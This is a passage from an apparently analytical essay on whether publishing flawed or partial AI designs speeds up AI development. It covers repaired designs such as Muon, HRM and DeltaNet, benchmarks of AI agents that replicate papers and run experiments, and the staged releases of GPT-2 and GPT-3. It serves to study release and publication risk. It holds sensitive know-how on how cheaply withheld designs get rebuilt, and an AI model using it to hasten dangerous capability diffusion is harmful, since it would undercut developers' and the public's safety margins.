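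Muon was one of the best optimizers in the study by Wen and colleagues, but its gain was only 1.1 times, far below the roughly twofold gain Moonshot reported. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested it on models with up to 72 billion weights and found that it matched or beat AdamW. Its advantage grew when the developers used more text for each update. The gain therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model as well as on its size.

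The difference greatly affects the counterfactual speed-up. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, an optimizer that doubles efficiency puts the developer six months ahead, while one that raises it by 10% gains less than a month.

Muon's central idea had also failed before. *Orthogonalising Gradients to Speed Up Neural Network Optimisation* (Tuddenham et al., 2022) described an optimizer that made the strengths of an update equal in much the same way. In the paper's best experiments, a well-tuned standard method beat it, and few people noticed the work. Another group had published a related method in 2015. Jordan and colleagues came to the idea mainly through work on Shampoo, an older optimizer. Shampoo is unstable without careful tuning, according to slides from ASAP Seminar's *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Jordan and colleagues changed the order of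 two steps and found a faster calculation.

The 2022 paper contained most of a valuable method and was public for more than two years, but it seems to have contributed little to the version that worked. People who favour publishing would expect this of a typical flawed design.

### Capsule networks

Admiration and attention don't guarantee that others will repair a flawed design either. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) proposed a new kind of network for recognising images. Hinton was already one of the most respected researchers in the field, and he had criticised standard image networks for losing track of how the parts of an object fit together.

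A capsule is a small group of artificial neurons that detects one kind of object or part. It outputs a list of numbers, or vector, whose length represents the chance that the object is present and whose direction describes properties such as its angle. Capsules that detect a nose and a mouth each predict where the whole face should be. If the predictions agree, the network strengthens both capsules' connections to the face capsule. It repeats this process, called routing, a few times for each image.

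The design did very well on handwritten digits, especially overlapping ones, and many researchers tried to extend it. But it did much less well on more complicated photographs, and the repeated routing was slow on graphics processors. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik et al., 2019) found that several routing methods often did worse than giving the connections equal or random strengths. As with HRM's hierarchy, the part that made the design appealing seemed to contribute little to its performance, but in this case nobody found another part that made up for it. Capsules have had little visible effect on leading AI systems.

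It is too early to call the designs that have led nowhere permanent failures. In 2023, two years after DeltaNet's publication, a reader could reasonably have dismissed it as elegant but too slow to matter, yet later work made it faster to train.

### Which designs people repaired

| Design | Main fault | Who repaired it | Time to first repair | Public code from the start? | Cheap to test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
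| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Training shortcut and a mostly unnecessary hierarchy | One researcher at Samsung | 4 months | Yes | Yes |
| Muon | Lost its advantage and became unstable in large models | Moonshot AI | About 4 months | Yes | Yes, on small models |
| DeltaNet | No fast way to train | A team led from MIT | 3 years 4 months | Yes | Yes, on small models |
| 2020 scaling laws | Wrong balance between model size and text | DeepMind | 2 years 2 months | No | No |
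| Capsule networks | Slow and weak on complex images | Nobody so far | – | Yes | Yes |

Public code probably made repair easier. HRM's method of deciding when to stop working on a puzzle needed a second full run of the model at every training step, which the paper didn't mention. Jolicoeur-Martineau found this in the code and removed the extra run. ARC Prize also built its experiments on Sapient's code. Without public data, Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct the Chinchilla results from a picture. But DeepMind corrected OpenAI's scaling laws without OpenAI's code, so a capable group can sometimes fix flawed work without it.

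The two fastest repairs were also easy to test. People could try a change to HRM in a day or two, and anyone could enter a modified Muon in the speed contest. DeltaNet was also easy to try on a small scale, but it lacked a mathematical rearrangement that experiments alone wouldn't have revealed. A quick test is probably most useful when the fault lies in a setting or formula that a reader can change.

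All four repaired designs had something sound in them. Repeated refinement helped HRM, equal strengths (or something like them) helped Muon, overwriting old values helped DeltaNet, and larger models did improve predictably. That sound element is the least useful feature for an author deciding whether to publish, because it is much easier to recognise after the repair. In 2022, Tuddenham and colleagues had a core idea close to Muon's, but their results gave readers little reason to think it was sound.

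Capsule networks also had public code and could be tested with little compute, so neither is enough to get a design repaired. To estimate how much either one raises the chance of repair, we would need to know how often unrepaired designs had them too, and histories leave those designs out.

### Why nobody knows the repair rate

The four repairs are a biased sample, since they are well known because the repaired versions mattered. Four repairs out of 20 comparable flawed designs from the same years would be a rate of 20%, but four out of 400 would be 1%. The earlier model's threshold for a speed-up is about 14%, so the four cases alone can't show whether publishing flawed designs speeds up work.

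Failures are hard to count because researchers rarely publish them, and a company that fails to repair somebody else's design has little reason to announce it. Jolicoeur-Martineau is an exception, and listed five failed changes to TRM in *Less is More* so that other people wouldn't waste time on them. One change replaced TRM's layers with a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each input, and made TRM much worse at new puzzles.

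It's also unclear what should count as a repair. Muon could be a repair of the 2022 optimizer or an independent rediscovery of its main idea. TRM kept HRM's loop but removed the hierarchy that Sapient considered central. Both would count as repairs under a broad definition, but possibly neither would under a strict one. The length of follow-up matters too, since a study that tracked designs for only three years would have counted DeltaNet as a failure.

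A reliable estimate of how often flawed designs are later made to work would require a cohort study, which nobody seems to have done. Researchers would choose papers and posts at random from a single year, without looking at what happened to them later. Reviewers would record each design's faults using only what people knew at the time. They would then follow every design for at least five years and note whether a capable group tried it, whether anyone made it work, how long that took, and whether the people who succeeded had read the original.

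Measuring the repair rate would require a large sample. If capable groups had taken up 300 flawed designs and repaired 30, the rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the whole range would fall just below the 14% threshold. If capable groups take up only one flawed design in ten, the researchers would have to start with 3,000. They could save time by sampling designs from 2020 and using archived papers and code, but the rate from that year might be too low now that AI agents can run many of the tests themselves.

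## Who can finish an incomplete design: compute, skill and AI agents

A reader who wants to turn a published design into a working system needs compute to test it and skill to supply whatever is missing. AI agents can now provide much of the skill for a few hundred dollars, but not the compute. Who can finish a design therefore depends heavily on how large a model has to be before the design helps.

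### Designs that pay off only at large scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods cut the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. They also considered whether new methods help large models more than small ones, and judged the effect negligible.

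Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, came to a very different conclusion. They started with a small transformer, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. They also measured the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older architecture that reads a text one token at a time. All the tested changes together made training only 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements partly overlapped. Other researchers' estimates for better data and a few other changes raised the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

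Most of the gap seems to come from improvements that become more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to 29 million weights. The transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTMs at reaching a low standard of performance, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. Extrapolating to a typical amount of training compute for 2023, they found that all the improvements together raised efficiency about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and the corrected balance between model size and training text that DeepMind published in 2022.

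The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because a model's error falls as a power of compute, and the exponent differs between architectures. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) for transformers and C^(−b) for LSTMs, where C is compute and a is larger than b. An LSTM then needs compute proportional to C^(a/b) to match a transformer trained with compute C, so the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^(a/b − 1). If a were 20% larger than b, each hundredfold increase in C would multiply this ratio by about 2.5.

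The extrapolation is long, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that LSTMs might have scaled better with more careful tuning. But when they made the gap between the two powers 25% larger or smaller, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that important methods may look modest in small tests, and that some might even make small models worse and large ones better. An author who tested a design on one graphics processor and found a tiny benefit could therefore sincerely call it wrong, even if it would work well at scale. Most readers would lack the compute to discover the mistake. Only the developers with the most compute could do so, and they would also gain the most from the design.

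A design can also need more compute than is currently available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising A from 10 to 20 does nothing until T also rises. Under this model, a design that nobody uses for three years might still speed up AI development in the fourth, once developers have more compute.

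The same paper accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding but suggests another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, the historical record partly reflects what researchers were looking for, and slower growth in compute might lead them to look for designs that work on smaller machines.

### Do leading developers have a secret sauce?

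Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed results from released models instead of running new experiments. They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a regression to separate four influences on the scores: compute, progress shared by all developers, advantages particular to one developer (the "secret sauce"), and a remainder they attributed to the individual model.

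Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The best model near the end of the period used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best one near the start, while shared progress in methods was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

Technique mattered much more for smaller models. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' proprietary techniques contributed about equally. Even among models from the same company, efficiency at the 90th percentile was 41 times that at the 10th.

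These figures support the claim that one more published technique will barely advance the frontier, but they don't show that designs are unimportant. Nearly all the models in the study use transformers, so the regression probably attributes the transformer's growing advantage to compute. It can't estimate the value of the next equally important design. The study also leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of compute for several commercial ones, although the main results hold without them.

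The two studies use "small" for models with very different amounts of compute, which helps explain why Gundlach and colleagues found little progress in small models and Mertens and colleagues found a lot. The first study's range starts at around 10^16 arithmetic operations, while the most efficient model in the second study's comparison took about 10^21.4, roughly 250,000 times as many. Mertens and colleagues also count gains from better data and from training a small model on a larger one's outputs, but their figures leave out the compute that went into the larger model.

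Many more people can finish a design if it helps on small machines, as the cheap repair of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model showed. Such a design will probably mainly make existing abilities cheaper. That is a serious concern if the danger comes from misuse by people with small budgets, but less of one if it comes from the most capable system in the world. Muon was an intermediate case, because it was cheap to test but only a group with a large cluster could repair it.

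### How well experts judge untested ideas

Even a skilled reader with enough compute has to decide which designs are worth trying. Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well experts can judge this. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out, which came from either a human expert or a language model. They then compared reviewers' scores for the finished projects with reviewers' earlier scores for the ideas alone.

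Before the experiments, the AI-generated ideas scored higher for expected effectiveness, averaging 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 4.13 for effectiveness and the human ideas 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly further on every measure, with overall scores dropping by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas.

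One reason is that reviewers of an unexecuted idea have to guess how the experiments will turn out. The way the ideas were selected may be another. The language model had produced thousands of candidates on each topic, and a tournament picked the ones that looked best. Ideas selected this way will usually be somewhat worse than they look.

This supports Leake's critics, because a persuasive design with no results gives a reader something to test but little reason to choose it over many others. The human ideas held up much better, possibly because the people who proposed them had run similar experiments before. An experienced researcher's untested sketch may therefore deserve more caution than an equally impressive one from a beginner or a chatbot.

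Models are also learning to predict the results of experiments without running them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models descriptions of 1,173 machine learning experiments and asked them to forecast the scores. The best models closed about half the gap between a simple baseline, which guesses that the next experiment will score the same as the last one, and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, models will close 90% of that gap by about 2030. A company with a good forecasting model could sort through thousands of doubtful papers and test only the promising ones, which would raise the chance that somebody picks up a good idea from an unknown author.

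### What a partial description is worth to an agent

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* comes closest to measuring how much a partial description helps. It uses the public speed contest in which Muon set a record. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the training time on eight processors from 45 minutes to under three.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this history into 19 tasks. In each one, an AI agent received the working code for one record and tried to match the next. Sometimes it got no help. In other runs it received one or more of three hints about what the next record-holder had changed:

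- pseudocode of the change
- a description in ordinary language
- a "mini-paper" that presented the change as a research article would

DeepSeek R1 drafted the hints, and people checked them and corrected them where necessary. The score was the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

For example, if the old record was ten minutes and the new one was eight, an agent that managed nine recovered 50% of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues tested four language models with five ways of searching for a solution, such as writing many independent attempts or repeatedly improving the best one. Each attempt could run for up to an hour, and each agent for up to 20 hours. The researchers made 6,840 runs in total.

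Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The table shows the lowest and highest averages among the five search methods when agents had hints.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Plain description | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Mini-paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
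| Pseudocode and description | 27–38% | 20–28% | 12–24% | 9–30% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Pseudocode at least doubled what o3-mini recovered, while a plain description or mini-paper helped it much less. Publishing the same change as a readable article, without code or pseudocode, would therefore have withheld most of the benefit to o3-mini. This doesn't hold for every model, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with the mini-paper under some search methods.

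A single hint usually made R1 perform worse than no hint. It apparently tried complicated changes and produced code that didn't work, whereas without hints it often left the original code alone. So a correct design can set back a reader who lacks the skill to implement it. R1 did much better with all three hints together.

Zhao and colleagues also tested o3-mini on a chain of records, where it had to build on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. A reader who has to supply several missing parts in a row may fail even if they could manage each part separately.

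The main limitation for judging flawed designs is that all the hints were correct. Nobody seems to have removed a step from the pseudocode or put in a wrong sign, then compared the result with giving no hint. The agents may also have seen some of the records during training, and all four models are now old.

There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models on these 19 tasks, but agents have since improved the live record. *Aster* (2026) describes the third AI system to do so, which cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. The two earlier systems had improved it by 0.9% and 1.3%. By April 2026, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to agents. These gains are small, and Aster's came from more efficient low-level code and from skipping unnecessary calculations. *METR introduces a new metric*, published by The Decoder, described the early results of METR's comparison of agents'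 costs with people's as underwhelming, but noted that the newest models could change that.

Descriptions still helped much stronger agents, including the best ones available in late 2026. In *D2K-Bench* (2026), five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs for graphics processors on 26 tasks, with and without an expert's design. With the design, they more often produced programs that were both correct and faster than Claude Fable 5's.

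### Turning whole papers into working code

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a more complete description. Agents had to replicate 20 machine learning papers from 2024 from scratch by understanding each paper, writing the code and running the experiments. The graders split this work into 8,316 items, with help from the papers' authors. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21.0% of the marks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on a smaller set of papers, the best early-2025 agent scored 27% and people who had or were studying for machine learning doctorates scored 41%.

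Many newer scores come from a cheaper version of the test that grades only the code and doesn't require the experiments to work. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) puts the cost of grading one full evaluation at about $832, and few groups want to pay that repeatedly. Agents scored above the human baseline on the code-only version in late 2025.

| Test | Agent's score | Human score |
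| --- | --- | --- |
| PaperBench, all 20 papers, early 2025 | 21.0% | – |
| PaperBench, subset, early 2025 | 27% | 41% |
| Code only, subset, December 2025 | 75.9% | 72.4% |
| Code only, all 20 papers, August 2026 | 75.1% | – |
| PaperBenchX, October 2026 | 59.1% | – |

The third row comes from *DeepCode* (2025), which compared its agent with the best of three attempts by doctoral students. The fourth comes from *DeepRepro* (2026), whose agent costs $10 to $12.50 per paper. A rival system in *ReproAgent* (2026) scored 73.7%, so several groups can now build such systems.

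Code that follows a paper faithfully may still fail to reproduce the result. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests AI agents on 93 paper-reproduction tasks from several scientific disciplines. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 59.1% in about six hours per task, but it passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. It averaged 73% on building the model a paper describes and 53% on validating the results. Averaged across agents, scores ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

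Published papers are themselves incomplete. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, observe that people who try to replicate a paper usually discover details it didn't specify, and have to form and test hypotheses as they would in original research. Falck's group is building a large set of replication tasks for training agents. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) also concerns agents that recover the tacit knowledge a paper leaves out. If these efforts succeed, developers will have trained agents directly in the skill needed to repair an incomplete design, even though the purpose of the work is to check published science.

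### Agents that design their own experiments

Replicating a sound paper is easier than fixing a flawed one, because the sound paper specifies what the agent should build. To repair a design with an unidentified fault, a reader has to choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. *TasteVal* measures this ability separately from programming.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. For each problem, a "Researcher" proposed experiments and a "Coder" carried them out and reported back. The Coder was always the same AI model, while the Researcher was either one of 20 models or one of 24 human experts. Every Researcher could use up to 40 hours on a single powerful processor. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the results with the best human attempt at each problem.

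A Researcher's score is the compute the expert needed to reach a certain result divided by the compute the Researcher needed. If the expert needed 20 hours of compute and the Researcher needed ten, the Researcher scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored 0.07. The leading score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. *EdgeBench* (2026) found the same pace in how much agents improve in two hours on a different set of tasks. The quality of the final results on *TasteVal* has doubled only about every 15 months.

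The difference in cost may matter more than the difference in efficiency. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing time, and one by a human expert cost $9,123. At those prices, attempting 100 flawed designs once each would cost about $28,000 with agents and more than $900,000 with experts.

*TasteVal* probably makes repair look easier than it often is, because all its problems fit on one processor and have a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real, whereas the best human experts first measured random variation and ignored any gains smaller than it.

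Agents would therefore find some of the imaginary designs from the start of this discussion much easier to fix than others. An agent could probably find the wrong sign in the proof-reward formula in an afternoon, since each test is short and the score either rises or falls. The memory for month-long projects would be much harder to fix because it lacks a whole training method, a realistic test takes weeks, and nobody has a good measure of whether a note was worth writing. For the layer-shuffling paper, an agent could rerun the experiment on clean test questions and show that the idea doesn't work, so other people wouldn't need to try it.

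To see how original the models' solutions were, Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model classify 540 submissions. Some only adjusted a standard method, some combined published components and some changed a component substantially. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts didn't submit any new components either, and 92% of the experts' submissions were adjustments or combinations. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for anyone to invent much, so this is weak evidence about what agents could do with more time.

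*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test with a more open-ended question. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on research problems from the same starting point as two human teams. It completed a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both papers it wrote. The survey also warns that an older model's score is a poor guide to a newer model's performance, and Opus 4.8 already scores well below Opus 5.5 on *TasteVal*.

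### Cheap repair or independent discovery?

AI agents change the effect of publishing a flawed design in two opposite ways. They make the design easier to test and repair, so publishing it helps others more. They may also find the same idea without reading about it, in which case publication makes less difference.

We can compare these effects using the earlier formula for the expected speed-up, S. Agents raise a, the chance that a capable group takes up the design, and r, the chance of repair. They lower W, the time a failed attempt wastes. But if agents can find the idea unaided, they also shorten the time until independent rediscovery, so a successful repair saves fewer months. The first row below is the vague sketch from the earlier table, and all the values are invented.

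| Situation | a | r | W (months) | Months saved | S (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agents | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 12 | 0.08 |
| Agents repair designs but rarely find them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 | about 3.0 |
| Agents would find this one a month later | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | about 0.2 |
| Agents would find it a week later | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | about 0.04 |

With these values, agents make the sketch more dangerous to publish if they would need more than about 13 days to find the idea without it. Publication matters less than before only if they would find it sooner.

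For ordinary ideas, the second effect may already be larger. Most of the successful solutions in *TasteVal* combined known components, and agents at several companies will probably try designs of that kind soon anyway. But publishing an unusual, half-working idea may matter more now than it did in 2020, because the evidence so far is that agents are better at finishing a design somebody has described than at thinking of a new kind of design. It took more than three years for someone to repair DeltaNet, but a similar design might be repaired much sooner today.

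It is hard to say how long this will remain true. If agents keep improving at the pace *TasteVal* suggests, they may become good at inventing designs too, and withholding a human author's sketch would then offer very little protection. The benefit of withholding designs that agents could repair will therefore probably shrink, perhaps within a year or two.

Compute limits both effects. Researchers who are 2.3 times as efficient need less than half as many processor-hours for their experiments, but in the data from Mertens and colleagues, the models near the top used 1,321 times as much training compute as those near the bottom. Agents can't close that gap for a small group, but they can help the group finish designs that work on small machines, which puts many more readers in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

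When a design is useful only at large scale, the readers who matter are still the few large developers with enough compute to use it. These developers also run the most agents, so they are the most likely to find an idea before anyone publishes it. If the leading developer already has the idea, publication would do little for it and more for a competitor slightly behind, who has enough compute to use the design but might have needed another six months to think of it. The first dangerous system would arrive hardly any sooner, but a careful developer in the lead would have less time for safety work before competitors caught up.

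## Staged and withheld AI releases, and how soon others caught up

Developers often describe a new AI system but keep part of it private. The time others took to rebuild the missing part is a rough measure of how much this delays them. In the five cases below, another group matched the system within four to seven months, although it took almost two years for anyone to openly share a match for GPT-3.

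| Release | Made public at first | Held back | Who matched it | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, a text generator (February 2019) | Paper, some code, smallest model | Three larger models, training data, training code | Two students at Brown University | 6 months |
| GPT-3, its successor (May 2020) | Paper, then online access | Weights, training data and software | DeepMind (privately), then Meta (shared with researchers) | 7 months, then 23 months |
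| DALL-E, an image generator (January 2021) | Sample images, then a paper and the image encoder | The part that turns text into images | Researchers at Tsinghua University and Alibaba | 4 months |
| AlphaFold 3, a model of biological molecules (May 2024) | Paper with pseudocode, limited online access | Code and weights | Baidu and Chai Discovery | About 4 months |
| o1, a reasoning model (September 2024) | Test results, a general description, online access | Training method, weights, the model's full reasoning | DeepSeek | 4 months |

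All five were famous systems that many groups wanted to copy, so an obscure design would probably take longer.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, the model could write a coherent nine-paragraph news article (Crootof, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*). OpenAI published a paper on how it had built and tested the model, but released only the smallest of four versions. It withheld the larger ones because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

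The smallest version had 124 million weights. OpenAI released the next version, with 355 million, in May, along with samples of text from all four versions. The 774-million version followed in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

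*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, reconstructs how OpenAI reached the decision. Staff tried out the model during 2018 and wondered whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some people urged them not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. The decision was partly symbolic, because staff wanted the field to get used to caution before anyone built something truly dangerous. They also wanted to go first, because they expected Google to release such models in the usual way. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed writing realistic long articles as an exciting use for a similar model.

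OpenAI withheld very little of GPT-2's design. The transformer architecture had been public since 2017, and GPT-2 was mainly a larger model trained on more text. Anyone who wanted a copy needed web text, some programming, and roughly $25,000 to $50,000 of computing time.

### The GPT-2 copies

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, the fake-news generator, along similar lines in under two months. They announced it in late May and kept the largest version off the internet, but gave it to researchers who emailed them. They also published training code, which OpenAI hadn't done. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, thought withholding models was the bigger danger, because researchers needed strong text generators to build detectors.

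In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need". The rest took him about 200 hours. Google lent him hardware for free, which he valued at about $43,000. Leahy wrote in *Addendum* that this hardware was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used, and that training took about a week.

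Leahy's copy, however, performed worse than the smallest GPT-2, which was already public, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post about the episode. Zellers thought that Leahy had trained it on too little text, probably with some wrong settings, and could have done much better with another month and more money. Leahy also thought he knew how to fix it, and that even the broken version might save other people time. He was therefore deciding whether to publish a broken model that a reader could probably repair.

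Leahy first talked to Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and two of the researchers behind GPT-2. They told him more about possible misuse, including Russian disinformation, but didn't persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that the field needed a habit of caution before it built far more powerful systems. Leahy agreed immediately and kept the model private. Asking one or two trusted readers is safer than announcing a plan publicly, as Leahy did, but Shlegeris later confirmed that he wouldn't have got in touch if Leahy had raised the matter only in private.

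On 20 August, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had publicly released a model of the largest size. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, put their copy online. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, it took only one group to make such a model public, even though the others had held back.

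Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the first two, both students, had not worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's code. OpenAI had given few details of how it cleaned its training text, so they made up their own rules, such as discarding documents shorter than 128 tokens. Their model still scored about as well as OpenAI's on most tests, so they didn't need OpenAI's exact cleaning method. Many other details missing from published designs can probably be replaced in the same way.

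The students estimated that one training run cost about $50,000. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google on ten runs, and the first run turned out best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. In September Salesforce released a slightly larger model whose output was easier to steer.

Google provided computing for the Grover, Leahy, Brown and Salesforce projects, covering a training expense that was supposed to slow down copying. Gokaslan thought Google wanted to show that such models were easier to train on its own chips than on NVIDIA's. NVIDIA later published code for training even larger models on its own hardware.

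### What OpenAI did with the nine months

Shevlane estimated that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2, and he called the staged release a partial success. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs kept their larger models private until OpenAI released its own, even though AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated. Google and Microsoft quietly withheld some language models. Large companies could enforce such decisions through internal review, but universities had little power to stop their researchers from publishing.

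Four outside research groups studied the larger models during the delay. One, at Cornell University, asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives average scores out of ten of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI was more willing to release the largest version because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million one. Another group, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

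OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's writing, but didn't consider this good enough to use alone. For example, if 1% of the posts on a website were machine-written and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds of post, only about 16% of the posts it flagged would be machine-written. OpenAI thought a practical detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

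By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues had seen online discussions of misusing GPT-2, but the participants showed little technical skill and had mostly lost interest by May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed that interest to press coverage of the original announcement. Leahy told Shevlane that the mystery around GPT-2 made copying it more attractive. A quiet delay might therefore have lasted longer than a public one, though it would not have started a debate about publication.

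The delay helped OpenAI understand the risk more than it helped build a defence. OpenAI learned that the immediate danger was smaller than it had feared, but reliable detection was still not possible. It also concluded that secrecy could no longer protect the largest model, because determined people could rebuild it from what was already public. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

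### GPT-3

OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept the model on its own computers. Outsiders could use it only by sending it text through an online interface.

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines how models like GPT-3 spread, using case studies of nine models. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. But it didn't publish a paper on Gopher until December 2021, so an outsider would have thought DeepMind was 19 months behind. An author could easily make the same mistake by assuming that nobody else has an idea because nobody has published it.

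In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Researchers had to apply for the weights. A volunteer group called EleutherAI had also tried to match GPT-3 but had to settle for a much smaller model.

Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by expertise. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and OPT-175B's $1.7 million. Part of the difference came from newer processors, which could be up to six times as efficient. Copying GPT-2 had cost about $50,000, so a sponsored student could do it within months. GPT-3 was too expensive to copy that way, and as far as Cottier knew, only well-funded companies and their partners built anything like it in the first two years.

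In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. The leading companies already had enough processors, data and staff, but Cottier thought they hadn't known how useful such large models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that the company had already started on larger language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

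Published code and settings mattered more to weaker groups. Cottier estimated that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks. EleutherAI also saved about a month by copying the training settings in the GPT-3 paper. Each release of tools, smaller models or datasets made the next copy a little easier, which Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade".

Interest in GPT-3 grew more after people with online access began posting examples of what it could do than when the paper came out. Keeping the weights private did not hide how well the model worked. Leahy, who had since come to think that OpenAI published too much, told Shevlane that the paper itself did almost all the damage, because it showed that making models larger was enough.

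Cottier estimated that without the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, another group would have needed about six more months to discover the same things, again with a range of 1 to 18 months. Those papers were among the most influential in AI, so a typical flawed design would presumably save far less time. His estimates rest on a few cases and a lot of personal judgement, but they suggest that a short delay can matter. OpenAI held the GPT-3 paper back for about four months and DeepMind held Gopher back for about nine, both partly to slow the spread of powerful models.

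### DALL-E

In January 2021, OpenAI showed pictures made by DALL-E, and it described the method in a paper soon afterwards. OpenAI's *DALL-E* repository includes code for the part that compresses an image into tokens, but not for the transformer that generates those tokens from text.

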